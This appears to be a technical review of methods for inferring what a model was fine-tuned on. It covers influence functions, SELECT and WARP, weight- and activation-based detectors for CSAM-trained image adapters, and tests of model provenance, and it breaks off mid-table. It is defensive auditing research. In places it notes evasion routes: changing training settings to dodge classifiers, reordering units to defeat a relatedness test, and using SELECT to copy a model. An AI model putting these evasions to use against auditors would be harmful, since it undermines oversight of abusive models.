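*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times, and averaged the correlation over 50 test texts.

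| Method | Rank correlation | What it needs besides the training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAGIC | 0.983 | The whole training run, step by step |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | Several checkpoints saved during training |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | The finished model |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | The finished model |

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) works so well because, instead of using the formula above, it goes back through every training step and calculates exactly how a small change in each example's weight would have carried through to the end of training. On a LoRA fine-tune of Gemma-2B with 1% of the data removed, its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the real losses, while two older methods did no better than guessing. Each test text takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) presents a version that takes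 less computation, but it reached only 39% of MAGIC's score on small language models when its budget was a tenth of the number of test texts.

MAGIC can also find hazardous data for a developer who has the whole training run. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA, partly on hazardous biology texts, and used MAGIC to rank the training tokens by influence. When they retrained without the top 10% of tokens, the model's loss on biosecurity questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

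Someone who downloads an adapter from a hub can't replay its training run, so they can use only the weaker methods in the table. These methods do particularly badly when harmful examples are rare. Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral with LoRA on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, prompted the models to give harmful answers, and checked whether the top-ranked training example was a harmful one. When half the examples were harmful, three influence methods were right 82% to 95% of the time. When 20 of 250 were harmful, they were right 0.1% to 7.3% of the time on Llama-2 and 10% to 21% on Mistral. Picking an example at random would be right 8% of the time.

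In the same test, a search that compared the model's internal activations for the harmful answer with those for each training example was right at least 96% of the time. For someone who has the training folder and wants to find the harmful files in it, this kind of similarity search is probably better than influence. But an auditor searching a collection of public text would find many examples that resemble the answer, whether or not the uploader had used them.

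### Influence is not evidence of use

All of these experiments ranked examples that the researchers knew were in the training data. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, also assume that the investigator has the training set, but only the finished model and no way to repeat the original training. They argue that the investigator therefore can't determine how much an example contributed, but can measure the model's sensitivity to it by training a little further with and without it. Influence estimates agreed only weakly with the results of this further training for a fine-tuned BERT language model, and much better for small models trained on tabular data.

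Without the training set, the auditor can't calculate the Hessian properly, because it is an average over the real training examples. The bigger problem is that the formula gives a score to any text, whether or not it was in the training data. In the one-parameter example, the number 7 was never in the training data, but its gradient at θ = 3 is −4, so its influence on the test is −8, which is stronger than the −6 of the number that was. A high score means only that an example would have pushed the model that way if the uploader had used it.

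Real training examples can even rank near the bottom. If a fine-tune has memorised a text, its loss on that text is close to zero, so the gradient and the influence are too. Ran and colleagues treated a small gradient as a sign of membership, which is nearly the opposite of ranking by influence. Some methods keep memorised texts from ranking low by scaling all gradients to the same length, but that has side effects. When Sindlinger and colleagues used this scaling, 22% of the sentences ranked as most influential for a fact were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

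Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influential examples at least contain what the model learned. They trained small language models from scratch with and without the sentences that showed a grammar pattern or stated a fact, then looked at the ten most influential sentences for each test. For one grammar pattern, up to 86% of these sentences contained it, but for facts the figure was at most 35%. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact like "Paris is the capital of France" named only one of the two places, and 19% named both. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence scores could lead to "unwarranted blame", although they had the complete training data.

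### SELECT: matching the weight difference

An auditor who doesn't know what a fine-tune was for also has no obvious test text to start from. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, avoid needing one by using the weight difference as the target. Their method, SELECT, looks for texts that would move the base model towards the fine-tune:

1. Collect a large pool of public text. If the fine-tune is a classifier, use it to label every text, because training requires labels.
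2. Compute the gradient of each text at the base model. To save memory, use only the last layer and compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection.
3. Project each gradient onto the weight difference. With θ₀ for the base model's parameters and θ_f for the fine-tune's, the score of a text x is −∇L(x; θ₀) · (θ_f − θ₀). It is high if a training step on x would move the base model towards the fine-tune.
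4. Repeat this at several points on the straight line between the two models, because a text that pulls the right way at the start of training may not do so later. These interpolated checkpoints stand in for the real ones, which the uploader hasn't shared.
5. Choose texts one at a time, so that the sum of their gradients points as closely as possible along the weight difference.

Morris and colleagues print the score without a minus sign, but it needs one because a training step moves against the gradient. It is reasonable to use the base model's gradients because they already show which way training on each text would push the model, as *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) notes.

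The last step matters because the texts with the highest individual scores tend to be alike. Suppose the weight difference points along (1, 1), and three texts would push the model by (1.1, 0), (1.1, 0) and (0, 1). The first two score 1.1 each and the third scores 1. Taking the top two gives a total push of (2.2, 0), which is 45 degrees off. Taking one of them and the third gives (1.1, 1), which is less than 3 degrees off. The method selects this better pair only if it compares directions, but the objective printed in the paper is a plain sum of scores, which the top-scoring texts would already maximise.

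To test SELECT, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 examples from a classification dataset such as AG News, in which each news article is labeled with one of four topics. They then chose 1,000 texts from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, trained a new model on them, and measured its accuracy on the original task.

| Training data for the new model | AG News | DBPedia | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
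| Random passages | 65.6% | 40.2% | 55.2% |
| Highest individual scores | 48.0% | 20.5% | 53.2% |
| SELECT | 80.1% | 59.9% | 63.8% |
| The true data | 88.3% | 88.0% | 80.9% |

This is a good result for somebody who wants to copy the model, but a warning for an auditor. The pool held Wikipedia passages and no AG News articles, so all 1,000 texts that SELECT picked were non-members. The new model's accuracy didn't help much to tell the sources apart either. It was 81.8% when Morris and colleagues used real AG News articles as the pool, and 79.2% with Wikipedia passages in the same experiment.

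### Data that works like the original

Morris and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2 models on ordinary web text. The 3-billion-parameter model had a perplexity (lower is better) of 3.3 when trained on random texts from the pool, 2.3 when trained on the texts SELECT chose, and 2.0 when trained on the true data. The abstract describes MSMARCO, a collection of web pages, as the training data, but the results section describes Wikipedia passages as the training data and MSMARCO as the pool.

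SELECT therefore closed most of the performance gap, but the texts it chose were hardly closer to the true training texts than random ones were. Morris and colleagues measured the distance in meaning between two sets of texts, which was 1.331 for random texts and 1.329 for SELECT's. Vocabulary overlap was about 85% for both. In a separate check, the distance fell to 0.685 when they replaced all the selected texts with true ones, so the measure does respond to real training data. They suggest that the distances barely differ because the pool already resembled the training data. A distance of 1.33 seems too large for that explanation, although distances may not be comparable between datasets.

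On the 1-billion-parameter model, the simpler method of choosing the texts with the highest likelihood under the model did almost as well as SELECT, leading to a perplexity of 2.63 compared with 2.61. Part of the improvement in the web-text experiment may therefore come from choosing predictable text.

Different datasets can produce the same weight difference because training adds up the updates from many examples. Suppose one text moves the parameters by (1, 0) and another by (0, 1). A training step on both moves them by (1, 1), and so does a step on a single text whose update is (1, 1). The weight difference is only the total, so no calculation on it can show whether the uploader used the pair or the single text.

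With many candidates, many different mixes of texts can explain the same weight difference. SELECT represents each text with 4,096 numbers and can choose from 10,000 texts. If each text can count slightly more or less, there are at least 10,000 − 4,096 = 5,904 independent ways to adjust the mix without changing the total. Using more of the parameters reduces this ambiguity. An adapter with 1.2 million parameters would in principle be enough to distinguish every combination of 1,000 files, as long as the uploader used nothing else and the weight difference was an exact sum of the files' gradients.

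The weight change from fine-tuning isn't an exact sum of each example's separate contribution, because each training step changes the gradients for the next one. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that training twice on the same dataset can produce different models, since the order of the examples and other choices are random. *f-INE* (2025) describes an example whose influence score was high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later. An auditor therefore can't infer a single dataset from the weights, or predict the exact weights from a dataset.

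### Proportions instead of examples

Estimating the overall mix of training data is easier than identifying the texts. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) scores texts against the weight difference in much the same way, also using the interpolated checkpoints, but averages the scores within each category of text. A small neural network, trained on other fine-tunes whose mix is known, then estimates from these averages how much of the training data came from each category.

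On four text datasets, the estimated share of each category was off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. Guessing equal shares was off by 15.4. A simpler estimate, which counts how many sample texts in each category the fine-tune predicts much better than the base model does, was off by 6.3 points for BERT and 14.1 for GPT-2. Interpolated checkpoints worked slightly better than real ones saved during training, which is encouraging because auditors never have the real ones.

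WARP needs labelled samples from the same source as the training data, and its estimated shares for the listed categories always add up to 100%. If an auditor listed sport, business and politics, but the uploader had trained on medical records, WARP would still divide the full 100% among those three. It also gives every listed category at least a small share, so a 3% share for a prohibited category doesn't show that the uploader used any of it. Identifying a subject without candidate texts requires other methods.

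### When the candidates are known illegal files

These methods might be more useful for checking a short list of candidates that are important in their own right, such as a database of known abuse images. An authorised body that already holds the images could compute their gradients at the base model and compare them with an adapter's weight difference, without generating new images. If an image's gradient aligned unusually well with that difference, the image could be worth investigating further. A company whose private dataset had leaked could do the same with its own records.

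A shorter list of candidates rules out most of the irrelevant explanations, but it can still produce false matches if the uploader used files that aren't on it. Suppose the uploader trained on one unlisted picture that moves the weights in the direction (1, 1), and the list contains two pictures that move them in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two listed pictures together would fit the change perfectly, even though the uploader used neither. Unlisted pictures from the same series, or legal pictures with similar lighting and poses, could cause this kind of false match.

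Comparing a match with what random directions would produce can also overstate its strength, because gradients from different files are often related. Nearly any photograph of a person will push an image model's weights in partly the same direction as other photographs of people. In an adapter with 1.2 million parameters, the cosine of the angle between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.0009, so a cosine of 0.01 would look like an 11-sigma result by that standard. The auditor would again need comparison models to see how large a cosine is normal for a file that wasn't used.

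The closest existing test comes from federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model and send in weight updates instead of their data. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) describes an attack that measures the angle between a record's gradient and a participant's update, then compares it with a threshold set using records known not to be in the training data. An update may cover only a short stretch of training, so one record can make up a noticeable part of it. A finished adapter combines the effects of the whole run, which should make a single record harder to detect.

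Morris and colleagues came nearest to testing a list of candidate examples on a finished fine-tune. They mixed the 10,000 true training examples into the pool at shares from 10% to about 90%. As the share rose, the texts SELECT chose were closer to the true data, and models trained on them performed better. They conclude that this method might locate leaked training data. But random selection from a pool that is 90% true data would also pick mostly true data, and they don't report how many of the selected texts were true training examples.

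No false-positive rate is reported for SELECT in any experiment, and the method as designed doesn't have one. SELECT returns as many texts as the user requests, even if the uploader used none of them. An auditor would have to add a threshold and test it on adapters trained without the listed files. The rate would need to be very low, because the auditor would be testing every file in the database at once.

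## Experiments on reading an image adapter's subject from its weights

A hub with no candidate files to compare can still try to determine what kind of images an adapter learned from. For CSAM, it can't do this by generating sample images, because that would be a crime. According to the UK AI Security Institute's statement *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, this left developers and child-protection bodies with indirect and imperfect tests, but a change in UK law will let a few authorised organisations test models directly.

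The hub can still analyse the weights, or run the model on random noise and record its activations, the numbers passed between its layers. Both methods require a classifier trained on adapters whose training data is known. Training CSAM adapters would be illegal, so researchers mostly use harmless stand-ins. Africa and colleagues, at AISI, used the apparent age of faces. Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, used adult pornography for most of their experiments. Creţu and colleagues used children wearing glasses in their study of training-data filtering, according to CISPA, a German security research centre. A model has to combine two concepts to draw a child wearing glasses, as it would for CSAM, whereas age and adult content each represent only one of the concepts in CSAM.

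### The direction an adapter adds

A layer of an image model multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights. An adapter adds ΔW to that matrix, which changes the layer's output by ΔWx. Africa and colleagues start from the simplest update that could teach a model one subject:

ΔW = γwaᵀ, so ΔWx = γ(a·x)w

The vector a represents a cue, such as a trigger word in the prompt. When the input resembles a, the layer adds a multiple of w to its output, which pushes the picture towards the subject. The number γ sets the strength of this effect.

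Real updates are messier. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits any matrix into a sum of terms like this one, ordered from strongest to weakest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is an output direction of length 1, each v is an input direction of length 1, and σ₁ is the largest strength. The method keeps only u₁, the leading left singular vector, from each layer. If the update has a single term, u₁ points exactly along w.

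Suppose ΔW has the rows (3, −0.8) and (4, 0.6). An input of (1, 0) changes the output by the first column, (3, 4), which has length 5. An input of (0, 1) changes the output by the second column, (−0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. The columns are at right angles, so their lengths, 5 and 1, are the two strengths, and u₁ is (3, 4)/5 = (0.6, 0.8).

If the uploader doubles the adapter's strength, the first column becomes (6, 8), but u₁ is still (0.6, 0.8). If they choose a trigger word that activates the second input instead of the first, the columns swap places, which changes v₁ but not u₁.

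The weaker direction, (−0.8, 0.6), is not included in u₁, so if it belonged to another subject, the fingerprint would miss that subject. This could matter on real hubs, where adapters may have several subjects, because Africa and colleagues trained each of theirs on a single concept. In their tests, keeping the three strongest directions instead of one raised the AUROC only from 0.979 to 0.985, but adapters with several subjects might benefit more.

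The way LoRA training begins also favours the output side. As the update is BA, with B starting at zero and A at random values, the first training step gives

BA = −ηw(AᵀAa)ᵀ

where η is the step size. The output direction w comes through intact, while the random matrix A scrambles the cue a. In the experiments, a classifier using v₁ instead of u₁ had an AUROC of 0.822, and adding v₁ to u₁ brought no improvement.

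For Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open image model, Africa and colleagues took u₁ from 16 layers through which the prompt influences the picture and joined these vectors, giving 12,480 numbers per adapter. Because a vector and its negative describe the same singular direction, the method first aligns the vectors' signs. The calculation can be done on an ordinary processor without running the image model.

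### Seven harmless categories

To test the fingerprint, Africa and colleagues trained 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5: 300 on faces grouped by apparent age, 300 on animal genera, 100 each on birds, scenes and objects, 47 on textures and 10 on types of land cover. They varied the rank, learning rate and optimiser at random, so that these settings wouldn't reveal the category.

A simple linear classifier separated each category from the other six with an average AUROC of 0.976. It picked the correct category 76% of the time, averaged over the categories, and mostly confused birds, scenes, textures and animal genera with one another. With shuffled labels the AUROC fell to 0.50, and classifiers couldn't predict the rank, learning rate or optimiser from the same vectors. With only three training adapters per category, the AUROC was about 0.87, and it levelled off near 0.97 with 80.

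The main weakness of this test is that each category came from its own dataset, so a classifier could do well by recognising a collection's resolution or framing, for example, instead of its subject. Africa and colleagues checked this with birds, for which they had adapters from two sources. A detector trained on the general bird collection recognised woodpeckers from the other collection with an AUROC of 0.77, and the reverse gave 0.85. With both sources in the training data, the AUROC was 0.957. The subject clearly affects the weights, but some of the accuracy seems to depend on having seen the source before. The lower scores across sources may also partly reflect the difference between woodpeckers and birds in general.

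A classifier that used only the strengths σ, and no directions, had an AUROC of 0.959, which also suggests that the seven categories were easy to separate. The categories must have differed in how far and how evenly training on them moved the weights. Those differences could depend on the variety of pictures in each dataset as well as on what the pictures showed.

### Apparent age

The age experiment avoids the dataset problem because all 300 adapters were trained on computer-generated faces from one collection, showing adults, youths or children. The AUROC for telling the three groups apart was 0.993. It was 0.987 for SDXL and 0.978 for FLUX.1-schnell, two newer image models. Each base model needs its own classifier because the number and size of the layers differ between models.

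Most uploads to a hub have nothing to do with age, and for those the classifier should assign similar probabilities to each age group. Africa and colleagues tested this on 627 adapters for scenes, textures and other unrelated subjects. With three age groups, complete uncertainty would be 33% for each. The highest probability for each adapter averaged 37% and never exceeded 70%, their cutoff for a confident answer. With zero errors in 627 adapters, the true error rate could still be up to 0.48% at 95% confidence, or 48 wrong flags per 10,000 unrelated uploads, assuming the uploads resembled the test adapters.

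They also tried 100 adapters for people without an age label, and again the classifier gave no confident answers. They treat this as evidence that the classifier responds to age and not just to faces. But every face has an apparent age, so if each of these adapters showed people of roughly one age, a classifier that had learned to recognise age in general should have been confident about some of them. Its uncertainty may mean that it works poorly on faces from another source. If so, it could also miss an adapter trained on ordinary photographs of a child.

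A real uploader may also mix pictures of adults and children. To test this, Africa and colleagues trained 270 adapters on mixtures ranging from 10% to 90% child faces, 30 at each level. The classifier's probability for "child" rose steadily with the share of child faces and crossed the midpoint when that share was about 55%. A hub that used the midpoint as its threshold would miss many adapters trained on a minority of child faces. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but would also flag more adapters trained only on adults.

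Looking for unusual adapters, which requires no labelled examples, worked for textures (0.96) and scenes (0.92) but did no better than guessing for age (0.49), so a hub can't rely on it to replace the labelled examples.

### Gaussian probing

Suriyakumar and colleagues run the model but never produce a picture. A diffusion model normally starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, until an image remains. In Gaussian probing, the auditor uses the same process to measure how an adapter changes the model:

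1. Load the adapter into its base model and leave the prompt empty.
2. Draw m samples of random noise, ν₁ to νₘ, from a normal distribution.
3. Run each sample through T denoising steps, and record the activations H at a chosen layer after every step.
4. Average all the recordings to get the adapter's representation, Φ.
5. Classify Φ with a linear classifier trained on adapters whose subject is known.

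Written out, the average is

Φ = (1/mT) × ΣⱼΣₜ Hₜ(νⱼ)

With 1,024 noise samples and 30 steps, Φ is the average of 30,720 recordings. Averaging removes most of the variation between noise samples and leaves the adapter's general effect on the model's processing.

For a small update, the effect is roughly linear:

change in Hₜ ≈ Jₜ × ΔW

Here ΔW is one long list of numbers, and Jₜ measures how sensitive the activations are to each weight in the base model. A weight change that hardly affects the activations therefore hardly affects Φ. A classifier that takes raw weights as input gives that change the same importance as any other of its size.

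Random noise also avoids legal problems. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that an earlier image-free method needs sample pictures of the suspected subject, which an ordinary auditor can't lawfully have for CSAM. Other researchers adjust their test inputs to get the clearest possible response. With CSAM, this might produce inputs that would generate illegal images, and a court might see the adjustment as an attempt to generate them.

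### Datasets and training habits

Suriyakumar and colleagues first tried the method on 1,000 adapters trained on innocuous pictures and 1,000 trained on adult pornography. They varied the rank from 4 to 256 and the number of training pictures from 1 to 1,000. They compared Gaussian probing with a classifier that used the raw weights, compressed by a random projection. Both were nearly perfect when the test adapters came from the same datasets as the training adapters.

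In a harder test, they trained the classifier without one innocuous and one pornographic dataset, then tested it on adapters made from those two. Gaussian probing still did well, but it beat raw weights only on SDXL, while raw weights did better on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev.

Suriyakumar and colleagues think classifiers using raw weights did better because they recognised the datasets behind the adapters. To show this, they trained classifiers to distinguish adapters made from two datasets of the same kind, such as two collections of innocuous photographs. Classifiers using raw weights could do this, while those using Gaussian probing were close to guessing on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev but partly recognised datasets on SDXL.

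This shows that raw weights contain information about the dataset, but not that the pornography classifier relied on it. Recognising familiar datasets shouldn't help with a dataset the classifier wasn't trained on, yet raw weights did better on such a dataset. This argument for preferring Gaussian probing is therefore weaker than the paper suggests.

The evidence about training habits is stronger. Among roughly a thousand SDXL adapters from Civitai, those for adult content had a median rank of 64, compared with 32 for the others, and twice the median learning rate. Higher ranks and learning rates both tend to produce larger updates. A classifier given only the size of each layer's update did about as well as one given the raw weights. When Suriyakumar and colleagues rescaled all the updates to the same size, the AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832 for raw weights but rose from 0.924 to 0.943 for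 Gaussian probing.

So the raw-weight classifier had partly learned the training settings that makers of adult adapters tend to use. It would be more likely to flag an innocent artist's adapter trained with the same settings, and an uploader who wanted to avoid detection could change them. Singular vectors don't have this particular problem, since u₁ has length 1 whatever the size of the update.

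### The test on real CSAM adapters

Suriyakumar and colleagues then tested Gaussian probing on adapters specialised for CSAM, which stayed with authorised bodies. They compared these with around 1,000 adapters from Civitai, some innocuous and some for adult content. The classifier labelled each adapter as innocuous, adult or CSAM, and it identified every CSAM adapter for all three base models.

Zewe, in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, an MIT News article, described this as identifying them "with 100 percent accuracy". It is 100% only in the sense that the test missed none of a small number. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding all of n independent adapters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still give a perfect result at least 5% of the time is

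p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Base model | CSAM adapters tested, all found | Upper 95% bound on the miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 15.3% |
| SDXL | 34 | 8.4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 4.0% |

A test that misses 15.3% of adapters would still find all 18 adapters about one time in twenty. To bring the upper bound on the miss rate below 1%, the researchers would need to test about 300 adapters for one base model without a single miss.

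Even these bounds assume that the adapters are independent and typical of those a hub would encounter. If one person made several of them from the same pictures, the real sample is smaller, and cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest) could have placed some of that person's adapters in the training set and others in the test set. Suriyakumar and colleagues withhold where the adapters came from so that nobody can use the paper to find them. This is a good reason, but it means outsiders can't check how varied the sample was. The researchers say the results show that the groups are separable in this data, not that detection would be nearly perfect in use.

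For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, the classifier mislabelled fewer than 1% of the innocuous adapters as CSAM. For FLUX.1-dev, the paper's text gives rates of 4.21% for innocuous adapters and 1.90% for adult ones. A figure caption gives a rate of 2–4% for adult adapters. Both could be true if the rate for adult adapters was higher on the other two base models, but the paper may have swapped the two groups in one place.

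The difference matters because Suriyakumar and colleagues regard a flagged innocuous adapter as an error but suspect that some flagged adult adapters really were trained on CSAM. If so, the error rate for adult content is lower than it looks. Someone with the authority to investigate those adapters would have to check.

Classifiers trained on raw weights did much worse in this experiment, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87 for detecting CSAM adapters. Raw weights contain far more numbers per adapter, and a classifier can't learn reliably from so many with only a few dozen examples.

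A bigger concern is that the CSAM adapters and the others came from different sources. Offenders may prefer certain training software or start from certain variants of a base model, and a classifier could learn those differences instead of the content. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested for this kind of problem in the pornography experiment by leaving out whole datasets, but they used only ordinary cross-validation for the CSAM adapters. An informative next test would train the classifier on CSAM adapters from one source and test it on those from another, with adult adapters made using the same software for comparison.

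The groups' activations could also differ because they were computed on different machines. Rounding makes activations vary slightly between machines, and Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that this is harmless because it affects all groups equally. That would not hold if an authorised body ran the CSAM adapters on its own machines and the researchers ran the rest elsewhere. The researchers checked that a classifier couldn't distinguish averages made from different noise samples, but that doesn't test for differences between machines. Running some innocuous adapters on the authorised body's machines would test for them.

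Restrictions on handling the CSAM adapters also limited the FLUX.1-dev test to four noise samples per adapter, compared with 512 for the other two models. With 30 steps per sample, that left 120 recordings to average. The smaller sample may have contributed to the higher rate of false flags, but FLUX.1-dev is also a different kind of network, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

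### Singular vectors compared with Gaussian probing

No one has published results for singular vectors on real CSAM adapters, but Africa and colleagues ran both methods on their harmless adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Task | AUROC, singular vectors | AUROC, Gaussian probing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apparent age of faces | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Animal genus | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| Seven categories | 0.976 | 0.986 |

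Gaussian probing was better at recognising birds, scenes and textures, and singular vectors were better at the other four categories. Averaging the two classifiers' probabilities raised the AUROC for all seven categories to between 0.99 and 1. It also raised the average share of adapters assigned to the right category, taken over the categories, to about 90%, from 74% with singular vectors alone and 82% with Gaussian probing alone. The two methods evidently make different mistakes, so a hub with enough computing power has good reason to use both.

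The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Gaussian probing. Africa and colleagues recorded activations at a single point in the middle of the network, while Suriyakumar and colleagues needed to combine several layers to get their best results on adapters from Civitai. Neither the age test nor the genus test shows what the extra layers would have added.

For a hub, computing time may matter more than these differences. Singular vectors require only a short calculation on the file, so the hub could use them to screen every upload and reserve Gaussian probing, which needs a graphics processor and thousands of runs through the model, for adapters that look suspicious or ambiguous. But any CSAM adapter that the first screen missed would never be probed, and nobody has measured how many that would be.

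Some uploaders fine-tune only the text encoder, the part of an image model that interprets the prompt. Africa and colleagues, who used singular vectors, didn't test whether their method could detect a harmful adapter of this kind. Suriyakumar and colleagues, who used Gaussian probing, found that recordings from the image network alone missed such adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Adding recordings from the text encoder raised the share of pornographic adapters found by 28 percentage points.

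### Earlier classifiers and an untested framework

Duszenko and Bielak (2025), in *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, released 100,000 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, each trained on 4 to 15 photographs from one of ten categories, such as dogs, cars or fruit. Their best classifier identified the category from an adapter's weights 42% of the time when they used 1,000 adapters, 81% with 10,000 and 93% with 50,000.

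All of these adapters had the same rank, learning rate and number of training steps, so they varied much less than adapters on a real hub. The training prompts also contained the name of the category, and the most informative weights were in the layers that connect the prompt to the picture. The classifier may therefore partly have recognised the word "dog" instead of pictures of dogs. Africa and colleagues tested this possibility for their own method by training adapters with random captions, and the method recognised the subjects just as well.

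Duszenko and Bielak also trained 160 adapters, half of them on sexually explicit pictures, and classified 98.1% of the test adapters correctly. But the explicit pictures were anime and manga drawings, while the neutral ones came from ImageNet and were mostly photographs. A classifier that could only tell drawings from photographs might have done as well. Duszenko and Bielak also chose the layer that performed best in evaluation, which tends to inflate the result.

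*Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (Budd, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), posted on a Cambridge University Press site in February, proposes combining several image-free checks. The framework would analyse how a model represents prompts, classify the paths it takes from noise towards an image, inspect its parameters, and encode the whole network for a classifier. Combining checks is sensible, since Africa and colleagues gained a lot from using two. But Budd and colleagues leave controlled experiments to future work, so they report no detection or false-positive rates.

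### What a flag shows

A flag from any of these classifiers means that an adapter resembles others associated with a certain kind of material. The flag can't identify a particular picture or victim, because the classifiers learned only categories. An age classifier would presumably also label an adapter "child" if a parent had trained it on family photographs.

Using an age classifier together with one for adult content wouldn't fully solve this. An adapter trained on legal photographs of children and legal adult pornography might set off both. Image models can combine concepts they learned separately, so a hub would have good reason to remove that adapter, but the flags wouldn't establish that the uploader ever had an abuse image. Researchers could lawfully test a classifier on the same problem by training some adapters on images of children wearing glasses and others on a mixture of children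 without glasses and adults with glasses, then checking whether the classifier can tell the two groups of adapters apart. Africa and colleagues haven't tested a combination like this, and they say that success with age doesn't guarantee success with CSAM.

The classifier trained on real CSAM adapters comes closer, but what its results show depends on how the examples were labelled. Suriyakumar and colleagues define a positive adapter as one trained directly on the prohibited material. Zewe describes the adapters in their test as "known for generating CSAM", which refers to their output. *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse imagery, describes 202 models on one dark-web forum in December 2025. Some reproduced the likenesses of child actors and influencers, and could have been trained on publicity photographs.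 If the test set included adapters like these, the classifier learned to recognise what adapters are used for as well as what they were trained on. That would make it more useful to a hub, but its results would be weaker evidence that an uploader possessed illegal images.

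## Experiments on reading what a language model was fine-tuned on

Most methods for finding out what a language model learned from fine-tuning compare it with its base model. The results can look plausible even when the auditor uses the wrong base model, so the first step is to check that the model was actually fine-tuned from the declared base.

### Checking the parent model

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, came across a wrong parent while measuring the weight differences between published models. One of the measures was the stable rank, which compares the total strength of a weight difference with the strength of its top direction. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values, from strongest to weakest, then

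stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank is 1 for a difference with a single direction and 500 for one with 500 equally strong directions. Altaf divides the stable rank by its largest possible value, so the results lie between 0 and 1. The difference between OLMo 2 1B and its instruction-following version scored 0.077, compared with 0.336 for random noise, so it looked like the concentrated change that real fine-tuning produces.

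But the cosine similarity between the two models' weights was 0.00, so they hadn't even started training from the same random weights. Altaf found the likely parent among the developer's other published versions. Its cosine similarity with the instruction-following model was 0.995, and the weight difference had a stable rank of 0.080, almost the same as for the unrelated pair. The model's documentation doesn't mention the mismatch, and Altaf hasn't confirmed its cause.

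For the seven other pairs of base and instruction-following models, the cosine was at least 0.99. It was 0.20 to 0.60 for models that developers had trained much longer on mathematics or code, so a cosine in that range doesn't rule out that a model was fine-tuned from its declared parent.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact test of whether two models are related. The hidden units in a layer have no natural order, so if two models started from different random numbers, unit 17 in one would resemble unit 17 in the other only by chance. Fine-tuning changes the units but leaves them in place. The test pairs up the most similar units of the two models and checks how closely the paired units' numbers agree. If the models are unrelated, every pairing is equally likely. With only ten units, the chance of perfect agreement would be 1 in 10!,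 or about one in 3.6 million, and it is far smaller in real layers, which have thousands of units.

Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models with the same architecture and identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷. One of the models had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than its parent. The test did not link two models that were trained on the same data but started from different random weights, so it detects shared descent rather than shared training data. Someone could defeat the test by reordering a model's units, which doesn't change its output. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that allows for reordering, but its error rate isn't mathematically guaranteed.

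Two fine-tunes of the same base model are also related, so a positive result doesn't show which one is the parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an auditor who tries several candidates has to correct for the number of tests.

Even with the right parent model, an auditor can learn little about the training data from the shape of the weight difference. Altaf fine-tuned models on instructions, Wikipedia articles and computer code, and the weight change from the instruction data didn't stand out from the other two. Wikipedia text with its word order scrambled produced the most concentrated change. To learn the subject of the training data, an auditor has to look at how the weight change affects the model when it processes text.

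### Activation differences

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this using text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning:

1. Run 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through both models. Record the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample.
2. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tune's and average over all the samples. This gives one vector δ for each of the five positions. Effects that depend on a particular text mostly cancel out, which leaves whatever the fine-tune adds to every text.
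3. Turn δ into words. Insert it into the model while it processes a prompt that repeats each word it contains, and record the most likely next tokens.
4. Add a multiple of δ to the fine-tune's activations while it answers 20 unrelated prompts, such as a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist. Use the largest multiple that still gives coherent answers.
5. Give the tokens and answers to an AI agent, which can also send a few prompts to both models. The agent then describes what the fine-tune was for.

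For a model trained on false claims about baking, step 3 produced "Culinary" and "masterful", and in step 4 the joke turned into a cake recipe.

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from AI-written documents, and the rest had learned from data such as risky financial advice or a word-guessing game. Another AI model graded the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, a description needed the right topic to score 2 and specific facts to score higher.

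| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
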